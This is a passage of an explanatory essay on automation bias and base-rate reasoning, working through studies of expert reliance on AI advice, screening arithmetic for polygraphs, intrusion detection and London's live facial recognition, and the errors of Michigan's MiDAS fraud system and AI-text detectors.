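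The 7% is also hard to interpret as a rate of automation bias. No group repeated the task without the AI, and estimates of this kind are known to vary a lot. An expert who said 27% the first time might have said 23% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate was also wrongly below 25%, the study would have counted the change as automation bias. On the other hand, the 560 judgements include many in which the AI could not have misled the expert, because the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. The rate among the remaining judgements must have been higher than 7%.

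Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university and came from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and cadets did so in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

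Military training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish this. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before many people had used a chatbot. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their own answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

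Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that excessive distrust was much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so only about half of the trials can have had correct advice, and a rate of 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct suggestions. The researchers probably counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. Someone who was already right when the AI agreed with them would then count as having rejected good advice.

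Encouragingly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions.

### Time pressure and experience

Time pressure ought to make people rely on a machine more, because they have less time to check it. The pathology study partly supports this. With a ten-second limit, the weight that experts gave to the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. But they gave up the same number of correct judgements for wrong ones, 19 out of 280, with and without the limit. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, though with so few cases the difference may be due to chance.

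*Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier studies that disagree about how time pressure affects reliance on automation, some of which found that people relied on it less when time was short. A real example is the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

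These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A deadline leaves people less time to examine the evidence, so they fall back on whichever answer is most readily available. A pathologist with no firm opinion and a number on the screen falls back on the machine's answer, while a crew that already believes it is under attack falls back on its own. If this is right, a rushed caseworker who sees the flag before anything else will tend to approve it.

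The evidence on experience is also mixed. In the pathology study, experts with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI less than those with under five years, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and automation bias occur in both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

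One possible reason is that "experience" covers two different things. A pathologist who has looked at tissue for years makes better estimates of her own, so she has less reason to defer to the machine. Pilots may instead learn, from years of flying with automation that nearly always works, that there is seldom an error to find. A long-serving caseworker could have both kinds of experience, and the first would make her rely on the machine less while the second would make her rely on it more.

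### What agreement with the machine can show

An auditor who finds that the caseworker approves 98% of the software's flags can't tell from that rate alone whether she has automation bias or defers sensibly. Her wrong approvals don't prove bias either, since a confusing file may mislead the software and a careful person in the same way.

To test whether the software is influencing the caseworker, the auditor could give the same files without the flags to comparable staff, much as Skitka did with the flight simulator. If they clear many honest claimants whom the caseworker did not, the flags are probably affecting her decisions. A record of which documents she opened would help show whether she didn't check the evidence, or checked it and followed the software anyway.

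Even an unopened file doesn't prove that the caseworker relies too much on the machine. If the payslips are hard to obtain and rarely clear anyone, she may be right not to check them. To judge that, the auditor needs to know how long a check takes, how often it finds an error, how much an error harms the claimant and how many of the flags are wrong. The caseworker needs the same information, and neither of them can get it from an approval rate of 98%.

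## Rare targets: why most alarms from an accurate system can be false

An auditor can estimate how many flags are wrong without opening a single file, given the software's sensitivity (s) and specificity (t) and the base rate of fraud (p). Every flag falls on either a fraudulent claim or an honest one. Fraudulent claims are a share p of all claims and the software flags a share s of them, so true flags amount to s × p of all claims. Honest claims are a share 1 − p and the software flags 1 − t of them, so false flags amount to (1 − t) × (1 − p). The positive predictive value is the true flags divided by all the flags:

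positive predictive value = sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given fraud (the sensitivity) into the probability of fraud given a flag. For the benefits office, it gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.03), or 72.7%, as before.

Suppose that a much better system, with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, screens a million people for a much rarer target, which is present in one in 1,000 of them. It flags 990 of the 1,000 true cases, but also 1% of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990. Only 990 of the 10,980 people flagged, or 9%, are true cases, even though the system is 99% accurate.

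The table gives the share of flags that are right at other base rates, for this system and for the benefits office software.

| Base rate | 99% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 80% sensitivity, 96.7% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

Only in the top row does "99% accurate" mean that 99% of the flags are right.

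The number of false flags for each true one is (1 − t)/s multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where s is the share of true cases the software flags, t is the share of other people it correctly leaves unflagged, and p is the share of people screened who are true cases. The first fraction depends on the software. The second depends only on the people screened, and rises from 1 when half of them are true cases to 999 when one in 1,000 is.

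The same test can therefore be informative in one group and nearly useless in another. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) recounts an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid tests for COVID-19. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a positive result was correct 2% of the time when five people in 10,000 were infected, and 82% of the time when one in ten was. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean* reports a similar contrast for a prenatal screening test, whose positive results are correct 2% of the time for young mothers and 34% of the time in a group at relatively high risk.

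The same arithmetic applies to tests that use AI. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives the example of an AI tool that looks for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. About five in 1,000 fifty-year-olds have the disorder. If the tool tested 1,000 people of that age, it would flag 208, four of whom would have it.

A result that raises no flag is far more likely to be correct than an alarm. In the example with a million people, the software leaves 989,020 unflagged, and only ten of them are true cases. But when targets are rare, even a worthless test would be right about nearly everyone it cleared, so a record of correct all-clears is poor evidence that the test works.

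### Why specificity matters most

When targets are rare, a small improvement in specificity increases the share of flags that are correct far more than a small improvement in sensitivity does. The table starts from the same million people.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 100% | 99% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
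| 99% | 99.9% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 990 | 100 | 90.8% |

Perfect sensitivity would add only ten true flags. Lowering the false positive rate could remove thousands of false ones, because they come from 999,000 people. A buyer who wants mostly correct flags needs a false positive rate well below the base rate.

Establishing a rate that low requires many samples. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* examined 61 antibody tests. One, made by Zeus, gave no false positives on 70 samples without antibodies, so its measured specificity was 100%. With so few samples, however, its true specificity could plausibly have been as low as 94.8%. If one person in 100 had antibodies, up to 87% of the test's positive results could then have been false. For 49 of the 61 tests, most positive results could plausibly have been false at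 that base rate.

A tester needs about 3,000 non-cases without an error to be reasonably sure that a false positive rate is below one in 1,000. So a vendor who reports "100% specificity" should also say how many non-cases were in the test.

### How doctors answer the question

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2% if the test catches every true case, because there are about 50 false positives for each true one. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that only 18% of the physicians got this right and 45% answered 95%.

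Doctors did little better a generation later. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) repeated the study in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, 14 gave the right answer, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer was again 95%, which 27 people gave, according to a passage that Greenspun (2015) quotes in a blog post.

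Psychologists call this mistake base rate neglect. The 95% is the test's specificity, and people who give it as the answer ignore the base rate of one in 1,000. In a related mistake, people give the test's sensitivity as the answer. In 1982, Eddy reported errors of this sort among physicians. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* adapts his best-known problem, in which 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, mammograms detect 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. A woman with a positive mammogram then has a just under 8% chance of having cancer, but a doctor who confuses that chance with the sensitivity would tell her 80%.

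Some of the doctors who said 95% may instead have misread the question. If "false positive rate" meant the share of positive results that are false, 95% would be correct, and specialists do use the phrase that way, as the study of antibody tests does. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that stated the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong.

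Hefter and colleagues also asked how certain people were of each answer, and found that confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, but that comparison is tentative because one group had 19 doctors and the other had 11. The marking was also strict for half of the problems, where answers could differ from the calculated value only by small rounding errors.

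People do not always ignore base rates. Johnson and Tubau point out that the typical error changes with how the question is asked, and that some people give the base rate itself as their answer and ignore the test. A doctor or caseworker who has all the necessary percentages may still be unable to combine them.

### Why counts are easier than percentages

People do better on these problems when they get counts. In the mammogram problem, ten of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So of the 103 women who test positive, eight have cancer.

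Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, called such counts natural frequencies. Johnson and Tubau put the share of correct answers in their experiments at 16% with probabilities and nearly 50% with natural frequencies. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* gives 22% and 48%. For physicians, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report 46% correct with frequencies, and *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* gives about 10% with percentages.

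In another experiment, Cosmides and Tooby got 72% correct answers to a version of the Casscells problem that used counts, compared with 18% for the original. But their version also stated that the test catches everyone with the disease and explained in plain words what a false positive is, so the counts may account for only part of the improvement.

Later studies agree that counts help but disagree about how many people they help. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody solved the problem when it used percentages, but almost 30% did when it used counts. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* reports three studies in which everyone received counts, but only 14% to 17% answered correctly. It concludes that researchers have often overestimated how much counts help the general population.

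Researchers also disagree about why counts help. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that people evolved a mental mechanism for reasoning about things they can count, and that single probabilities do not engage it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also appealed to evolution, but added that natural frequencies require less calculation. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to divide eight by the sum of eight and 95. Supporters of the "nested sets" view, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, argue that the format works because people can see one group inside another, here the women with cancer among the women who test positive.

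Both sides accept that counts are not much better than percentages when they don't keep everyone in a single population, which weakens the idea that frequencies are special in themselves. For example, someone who reads that 80 of 100 women with cancer and 96 of 1,000 women without it test positive still has to account for how many women are in each group overall. Single-population counts make the calculation simpler and the groups clearer, which can explain this result without any claim about evolution. Johnson and Tubau suggest leaving the evolutionary question aside for now. Whether offices should use such counts to limit reliance on machines is a separate, practical question.

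### When the machine has the wrong base rate

Software can also use a badly wrong base rate, because it learns how common something is from its training data. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested what happens when people use such a system. Forty-six people in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They had read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. For each patient, they gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. They did this 60 times with each of two models.

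One model was trained on equal numbers of patients with each of the three diseases, and the other on an unbalanced set in which about 90% of the patients had dengue. The unbalanced model was 95% accurate on its own training data, compared with 83% for the balanced one. On test data with roughly equal numbers of each disease, the unbalanced model was 73% accurate and the balanced model 82%. A vendor who quoted the training results would have made the unbalanced model look much better than the balanced one, although it was less accurate on the test data.

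Before seeing any advice on a patient, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they took some account of its rarity. They chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers read as base rate neglect. The unbalanced model's advice multiplied the odds that a participant chose dengue over a cold by twice as much as the balanced model's advice did. As the trials went on, participants using the unbalanced model also became more inclined to choose dengue before seeing its advice. The researchers conclude that the model's bias and the participants' bias reinforced each other.

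That conclusion needs caution because the study had only 46 participants, and its tests of the combined bias were exploratory, since the researchers changed their analysis after registering the study. Participants neglected dengue's rarity only slightly at the start, so the model had little bias to reinforce. They may instead have learned from the model that certain symptoms suggest dengue. Dengue was also not rare in the experiment, because the patients came from a dataset with equal numbers of each disease. Neither model performed as it normally would, because the researchers arranged for each to be right exactly half the time.

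Participants also became wary of the unbalanced model. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. They still drifted towards the answer it gave most often. Scepticism about a system may therefore not fully protect people from forming an impression of what is common based on its answers.

### Screening for spies

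Polygraphs, or lie detectors, record physiological responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed whether US agencies should use them to look for spies among their own employees. The council calculated results at two thresholds for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, tested with a polygraph that had an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), not the share of correct results. The council did not expect real polygraph tests to be this accurate.

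| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% | 84.0% |
| Threshold set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

At the first threshold, the agency has to investigate 200 people for each spy it finds. At the second, stricter threshold, eight of the ten spies pass, and more than nine in ten of the employees who fail are loyal. The agency can still truthfully call the test more than 99% accurate, though passing everyone without a test would be 99.9% accurate.

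A polygraph looks far better in a criminal investigation than in staff screening, because the police test people they already suspect. In another of the council's examples, a somewhat less accurate polygraph catches half of the liars. If half of the suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying, but when the test is used on employees and one in 1,000 is a threat, that share falls to 0.4%. An investigator who has seen the polygraph do well with suspects could sincerely make the serious mistake of recommending it for screening staff.

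The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that screening might still deter spies or prompt confessions, as long as people believe the test works. But the same belief can lead an agency to relax its other security measures because everyone has passed. Congress had told the Department of Energy to take the council's review into account when it revamped its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

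### Looking for intruders in a computer network

Targets can be much rarer when a machine examines events instead of people. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that searches a computer system's activity logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation that each day produces a million log records and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. If every ten records are grouped as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

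If the software catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about three alarms a day, and two are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions with the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, which is a specificity of 99.9%, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of its alarms are real.

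Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. The best systems came close to it, but several had false positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high. Those systems date from the 1990s, so their results are weak evidence about today's software. The arithmetic still applies, and Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records, while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

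He thought the security officer would soon stop responding to these alarms, including the real ones. He had no experiments on computer security to cite, so he relied on research into settings such as power stations and paper mills, where operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong about half the time. The likely outcome is therefore disuse, the opposite of automation bias.

Differences in feedback probably explain much of why a low positive predictive value can lead to disuse in one workplace and overreliance in another. A security officer who investigates an alarm and finds nothing sees that the software was wrong, while a caseworker who approves flags without checking them can go on trusting the stated accuracy.

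*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

### The flag as a filter

Many people who work with screening tests would object that a flag is meant only to select cases for a closer look, and that a test can do this very well even if most of its flags are false. In the example with a million people, the software narrows the search to 10,980 people and keeps 99% of the true cases. The base rate in that smaller group is 9%, ninety times the original rate.

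This is a good argument, and medicine relies on it. Tests that are specific enough can avoid false alarms even when the target is rare. Laboratories that screen newborns for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare genetic disease, may run further tests on the same blood sample before reporting a positive result. In *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, every reported positive was correct in 15 studies, although the numbers were small. In the other studies, the percentage of reported positives that were correct ranged from 4% to 95%.

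Suppose everyone flagged in the example takes a second test, also with 99% sensitivity and specificity, and the two tests' errors are independent. Independence means that a healthy person with a false positive on one test is no more likely than other healthy people to get a false positive on the other. The second test flags 980 of the 990 true cases and only 100 of the 9,990 others, so 91% of the people flagged twice are true cases. It also misses ten true cases, which brings the total missed to 20 out of 1,000.

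However, the errors may not be independent, because whatever caused a false flag on the first test may cause one on the second too. The table shows what happens when the second test repeats a larger share of the first one's false flags but still confirms 980 true cases.

| Share of false flags repeated | False flags remaining | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 91% |
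| 10% | 999 | 50% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 16% |
| 100% | 9,990 | 9% |

In every row, each test can still have a specificity of exactly 99% in the whole population. A second test that repeats half of the first one's 9,990 false flags has that specificity if it also wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 989,010 non-cases. An office therefore can't tell from the tests' separate accuracy figures whether two flags are much better than one. To find out, somebody has to run both tests on the same cases and count how often they are both wrong.

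Some overlaps are easy to predict. A program that always gives the same output for the same file will repeat its errors if someone runs it again. Two programs that learned from the same past investigations may share the investigators' mistakes. The National Research Council recommended that agencies use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, but it noted that there was no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph might not help much, since anxiety about the test can produce the same responses as lying. A loyal employee who was anxious the first time will probably be anxious again.

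A human reviewer is also a second test. Suppose the caseworker judges the 110 flagged claims on their own evidence and, as in the earlier example, clears 24 of the 30 honest claimants and 16 of the 80 fraudulent ones. Of the 70 flags that remain, 64 (91%) are right. If she instead relies on the flag and clears only five honest claimants and no fraudulent ones, 105 flags remain and 76% are right, barely more than the 73% before her review. Her reliance on the flag has made her errors overlap with the software's, even though the file contains the same evidence.

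## Large numbers: how a small error rate becomes many wrong decisions

The number of honest claimants who wrongly lose a payment depends on how many claims the office handles, as well as on the software and the caseworker. The expected number of errors that nobody catches is

uncaught errors = N × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

where N is the number of cases, a is the machine's accuracy, and r is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. That share depends on how many cases the reviewers check as well as on how well they check them. If they look at half of the errors and recognise 60% of those, r is 30%.

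Here is the formula applied to two invented systems:

| | Small system | Large system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% |
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 200 | 7,000 |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases | 20 | 7 |

The large system makes a tenth as many errors per case as the small one but handles a hundred times as many cases, so it makes ten times as many errors in total. Its reviewers also miss 70% of the errors, compared with 20% for the small system. As a result, it leaves 7,000 wrong decisions instead of 200, which is 35 times as many. To keep the number at 200, its reviewers would have to catch 98% of the errors.

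For any one claimant, though, the large system is safer, because the chance of an uncaught error is 0.7% rather than 2%.

### Severity and reversibility

A count of errors treats them all as equally bad. Estimating the harm requires multiplying the number of uncaught errors of each kind by the loss each one causes, then adding the results. Suppose 6,900 of the 7,000 errors are needless letters that each cause £20 worth of lost time and worry, and the other 100 are stopped payments that cost £10,000 each because the claimant loses her home. The letters do £138,000 of harm and the stopped payments do £1 million. About 1.4% of the errors cause 88% of the harm, so a small drop in the number of errors would barely reduce the harm if the worst ones remained.

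The loss also depends on how long an error lasts. A wrongly stopped payment of £100 a week costs the claimant £200 if the office takes two weeks to correct it and £5,200 if it takes a year. A large number of wrong decisions can lengthen the delay by creating a longer queue of appeals. Some losses, such as an eviction, remain even after the office repays all the money.

A false match can be trivial for one person and serious for another. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the software wrongly flagged ten people during a year of face recognition on London's streets. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. But South West Londoner reports that officers held another wrongly flagged man, Shaun Thompson, for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest,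 although he had shown them several identity documents.

### The rate per face and the rate per alert

Live face recognition is a good case for working through real numbers because the Metropolitan Police publishes a count for every deployment. Cameras on the street compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. The force had not published a 2026 annual report by early November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, so the latest figures must be added up from the rows in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026). *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives the numbers of deployments and alerts for the earlier year.

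| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5% | 0.6% |

In 2026 the error rate per face, which is the chance that the cameras would wrongly flag a passer-by, was about one in 270,000. The error rate per alert, which is the share of alerts to officers that were wrong, was about 1,600 times as high.

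The Met's publicity gives the false alert rate per face, and so does its deployment list, even for a single afternoon. On 27 January in Barking, one of the software's ten alerts was false, so an officer there would have seen a 10% error rate. The column headed "False Alert Rate" gives 0.006%, because it divides the one false alert by the 16,935 faces rather than the ten alerts. For Uxbridge on 1 October, the list gives 0.00008%, although one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, and hardly any reader would notice a hundredfold error in a number that small.

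In London, the share of alerts that are correct is also high. Only about one passer-by in 1,600 set off a correct alert, but the false positive rate is far lower than that, so nearly all the alerts are right. The police list about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed, and leave about a dozen unclassified. Even if all of these were wrong, about 97% of the alerts would still be right.

British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The false alert rate was 0.0003% per face, the same as the Met's in 2024–25, but 100% per alert. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the force had scanned more than 500,000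 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and with no arrests directly from the technology. A system can therefore have a false alert rate of 0.0003% per face whether it finds hundreds of wanted people or none.

Police in Western Australia also calculated their error rate as a share of all faces scanned. They reported a rate of 0.00065% for a five-month trial, or nine wrong alerts among 1,380,882 faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which retells a Guardian report. The alerts led to 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. If each of those people set off one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of all alerts were wrong.

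Neither rate covers misses. A wanted person who walks past without setting off an alert leaves no trace in these figures.

### Better accuracy and wider use

Higher accuracy reduces the total number of errors only if the caseload grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy makes a tenth as many errors per case, so if it handles ten times as many cases, it will make as many errors as before.

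South West Londoner reports that the share of the Met's facial recognition alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The software had improved greatly, but the 2020 figure came from only eight alerts, seven of them false. By mid-October 2026, the police had had 17 false alerts that year, more than twice as many as in 2020, because they scanned millions of faces instead of thousands. At that pace, the Met would scan about six million faces in a year and get about 22 false alerts, twice as many as in 2024–25, with almost the same rate per alert.

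The watchlist has grown too, from 16,843 people at the start of January to 18,561 in mid-October. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on it, so the 17 false alerts came from roughly 80 billion comparisons. If the Met doubled the list and kept the same threshold, it should expect about twice as many false alerts from the same crowd.

The police cite accuracy as a reason to use live facial recognition more widely. The Met announced that it would scale up its deployments in the same statement that gave the rate of 0.0003%. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner cited 12 false alerts among more than three million faces and asked why anyone would choose not to use the technology. The Home Office wants a legal framework that allows use "at significantly greater scale". The Information Commissioner's Office's *Facial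 recognition in policing* describes the technology becoming more accurate and more accessible while live use spread quickly from two forces to many. Police might have bought it even without the gain in accuracy, once it was cheap and easy to use. These events fit the claim that accuracy encourages wider use, but we can't separate its effect from that of other causes.

### Reviewers do not multiply with the cases

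Suppose a team can properly check 5,000 decisions a year and catches 80% of the errors in those it checks. If it picks cases at random from 10,000 decisions, it catches 40% of all the errors. If the caseload grows to 100,000 and the team doesn't grow, it catches 4%, and at a million it catches 0.4%. Choosing the doubtful cases would help, but only if something in the file identifies them. To keep catching the same share of errors, the team has to grow as fast as the caseload, which may remove much of the saving that made the software attractive.

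Live face recognition has largely avoided this problem so far. The Met sends officers out with each van, and in 2026 they received about ten alerts per deployment, or roughly two an hour, so they have time to look at each one. But staffing the vans also limits how many faces police can scan, and the Met is now buying fixed cameras. According to Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras*, the supplier says the vans "limited scalability and created operational overheads". Someone still has to respond to each alert from a fixed camera, and the force could add cameras faster than it adds people to check the alerts.

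Human review, which should catch the errors, appears weaker in retrospective searches, where investigators compare a picture from a crime with a database of police photographs. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reports from an official inspection that British forces now make over 300,000 search requests a year, up from about 250,000 in 2024. The inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a Home Office survey of database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, and neither finding proves that checking got worse as searches increased.

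The same seems true of those who should oversee the reviewers. According to Head Topics' *Police Facial Recognition Oversight Failings Raise Public Confidence Risks*, a summary of the inspection, 22 forces submitted incomplete audit returns or none at all.

### One system, the same mistake

If a hundred caseworkers each misjudge 1% of claims, they will probably misjudge different people for different reasons. One may be harsh on the self-employed and another may misread foreign payslips. A single program that misjudges 1% of claims may misjudge everyone with a certain kind of payslip. The expected number of errors is the same, but an honest person whom the program rejects is less likely to get a different answer from another office that uses it. If five offices each wrongly reject 10% of honest applicants independently, all five will reject about one honest applicant in 100,000. If they all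 use the same program and give it the same information, all five will reject one in ten.

In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI-text detector in Turnitin, a program that checks students' work for plagiarism. The university explained that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged for AI use. That calculation assumes that students wrote every paper themselves. If they had used AI for a fifth of the papers, 600 would have been wrongly flagged.

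How those flags are distributed among students matters as much as their number. If 100 honest students each submit 40 papers during their degree, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag 40 of the 4,000 papers. If its errors are independent, about 33 students will get at least one false flag, usually just one. If it always mistakes one student's style for a machine's and makes no other mistakes, that student will get all 40. Her teachers would probably take the repeated flags as confirmation, even though they all result from the same error.

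Real detectors probably fall in between. In 2023, Stanford researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for a test of English as a foreign language, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, and all seven are now old, but the study shows that false flags can cluster on people who write in a similar way.

The Met's false alerts may also have clustered. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in its annual report were from black ethnic backgrounds, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If the software misidentified all groups at the same rate and half of the passers-by were black, eight or more of the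 ten would be black about one time in 20 by chance. If 30% of the passers-by were black, this would happen about one time in 600. A watchlist with many black people on it could also produce the imbalance.

Human caseworkers also make the same mistakes as each other when they share a prejudice or follow the same bad manual, and a rejected applicant can't easily prove the mistake. One advantage of a program's repeated error is that someone who finds it can correct it everywhere at once and list the people it affected.

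### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to people whose claims did not match. If someone did not reply in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud without human review. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended.

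MiDAS also sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who worked for the first month, lost the job and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have been working while claiming. This is a repeated error of the kind just described, because it affects honest people with the same pattern of work every time.

The agency later reviewed its findings from October 2013 to August 2015. By 2017 it had reported these results:

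| How the agency made the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The share of errors was much lower when people were involved, but this doesn't show how many errors they caught, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings that involved people were still wrong, so human involvement was a poor safeguard.

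These are shares of the findings, not of all claims, so the system could still have had a high stated accuracy. If MiDAS had screened a million claims (an invented number), the 44,100 wrong findings would have affected 4.4% of them. The agency could then have called the system more than 95% accurate, not counting any fraud it missed.

The errors were severe and slow to correct. The penalty for fraud could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repaying it, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could also sue the state for damages. That October, seven years after the last of the findings under review, the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

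### Scanning private messages

Scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material would involve far more decisions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to look for such material, including in encrypted messages. In 2024 a group of scientists estimated the likely errors in an open letter. WhatsApp users send about 140 billion messages a day. If the software checked only one message in 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, it would raise 1.4 million false alarms every day.

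The figure is too high for Europe alone, because WhatsApp's users live all over the world, and it depends on the assumed false positive rate of 0.1%. Software that recognises copies of known illegal images can have a much lower rate than software that judges new pictures or conversations. At one false alarm in ten million checked messages, the letter's total would fall to 140 a day, which people could review. Both sides can therefore accept the arithmetic and still disagree about how accurate the technology can be.

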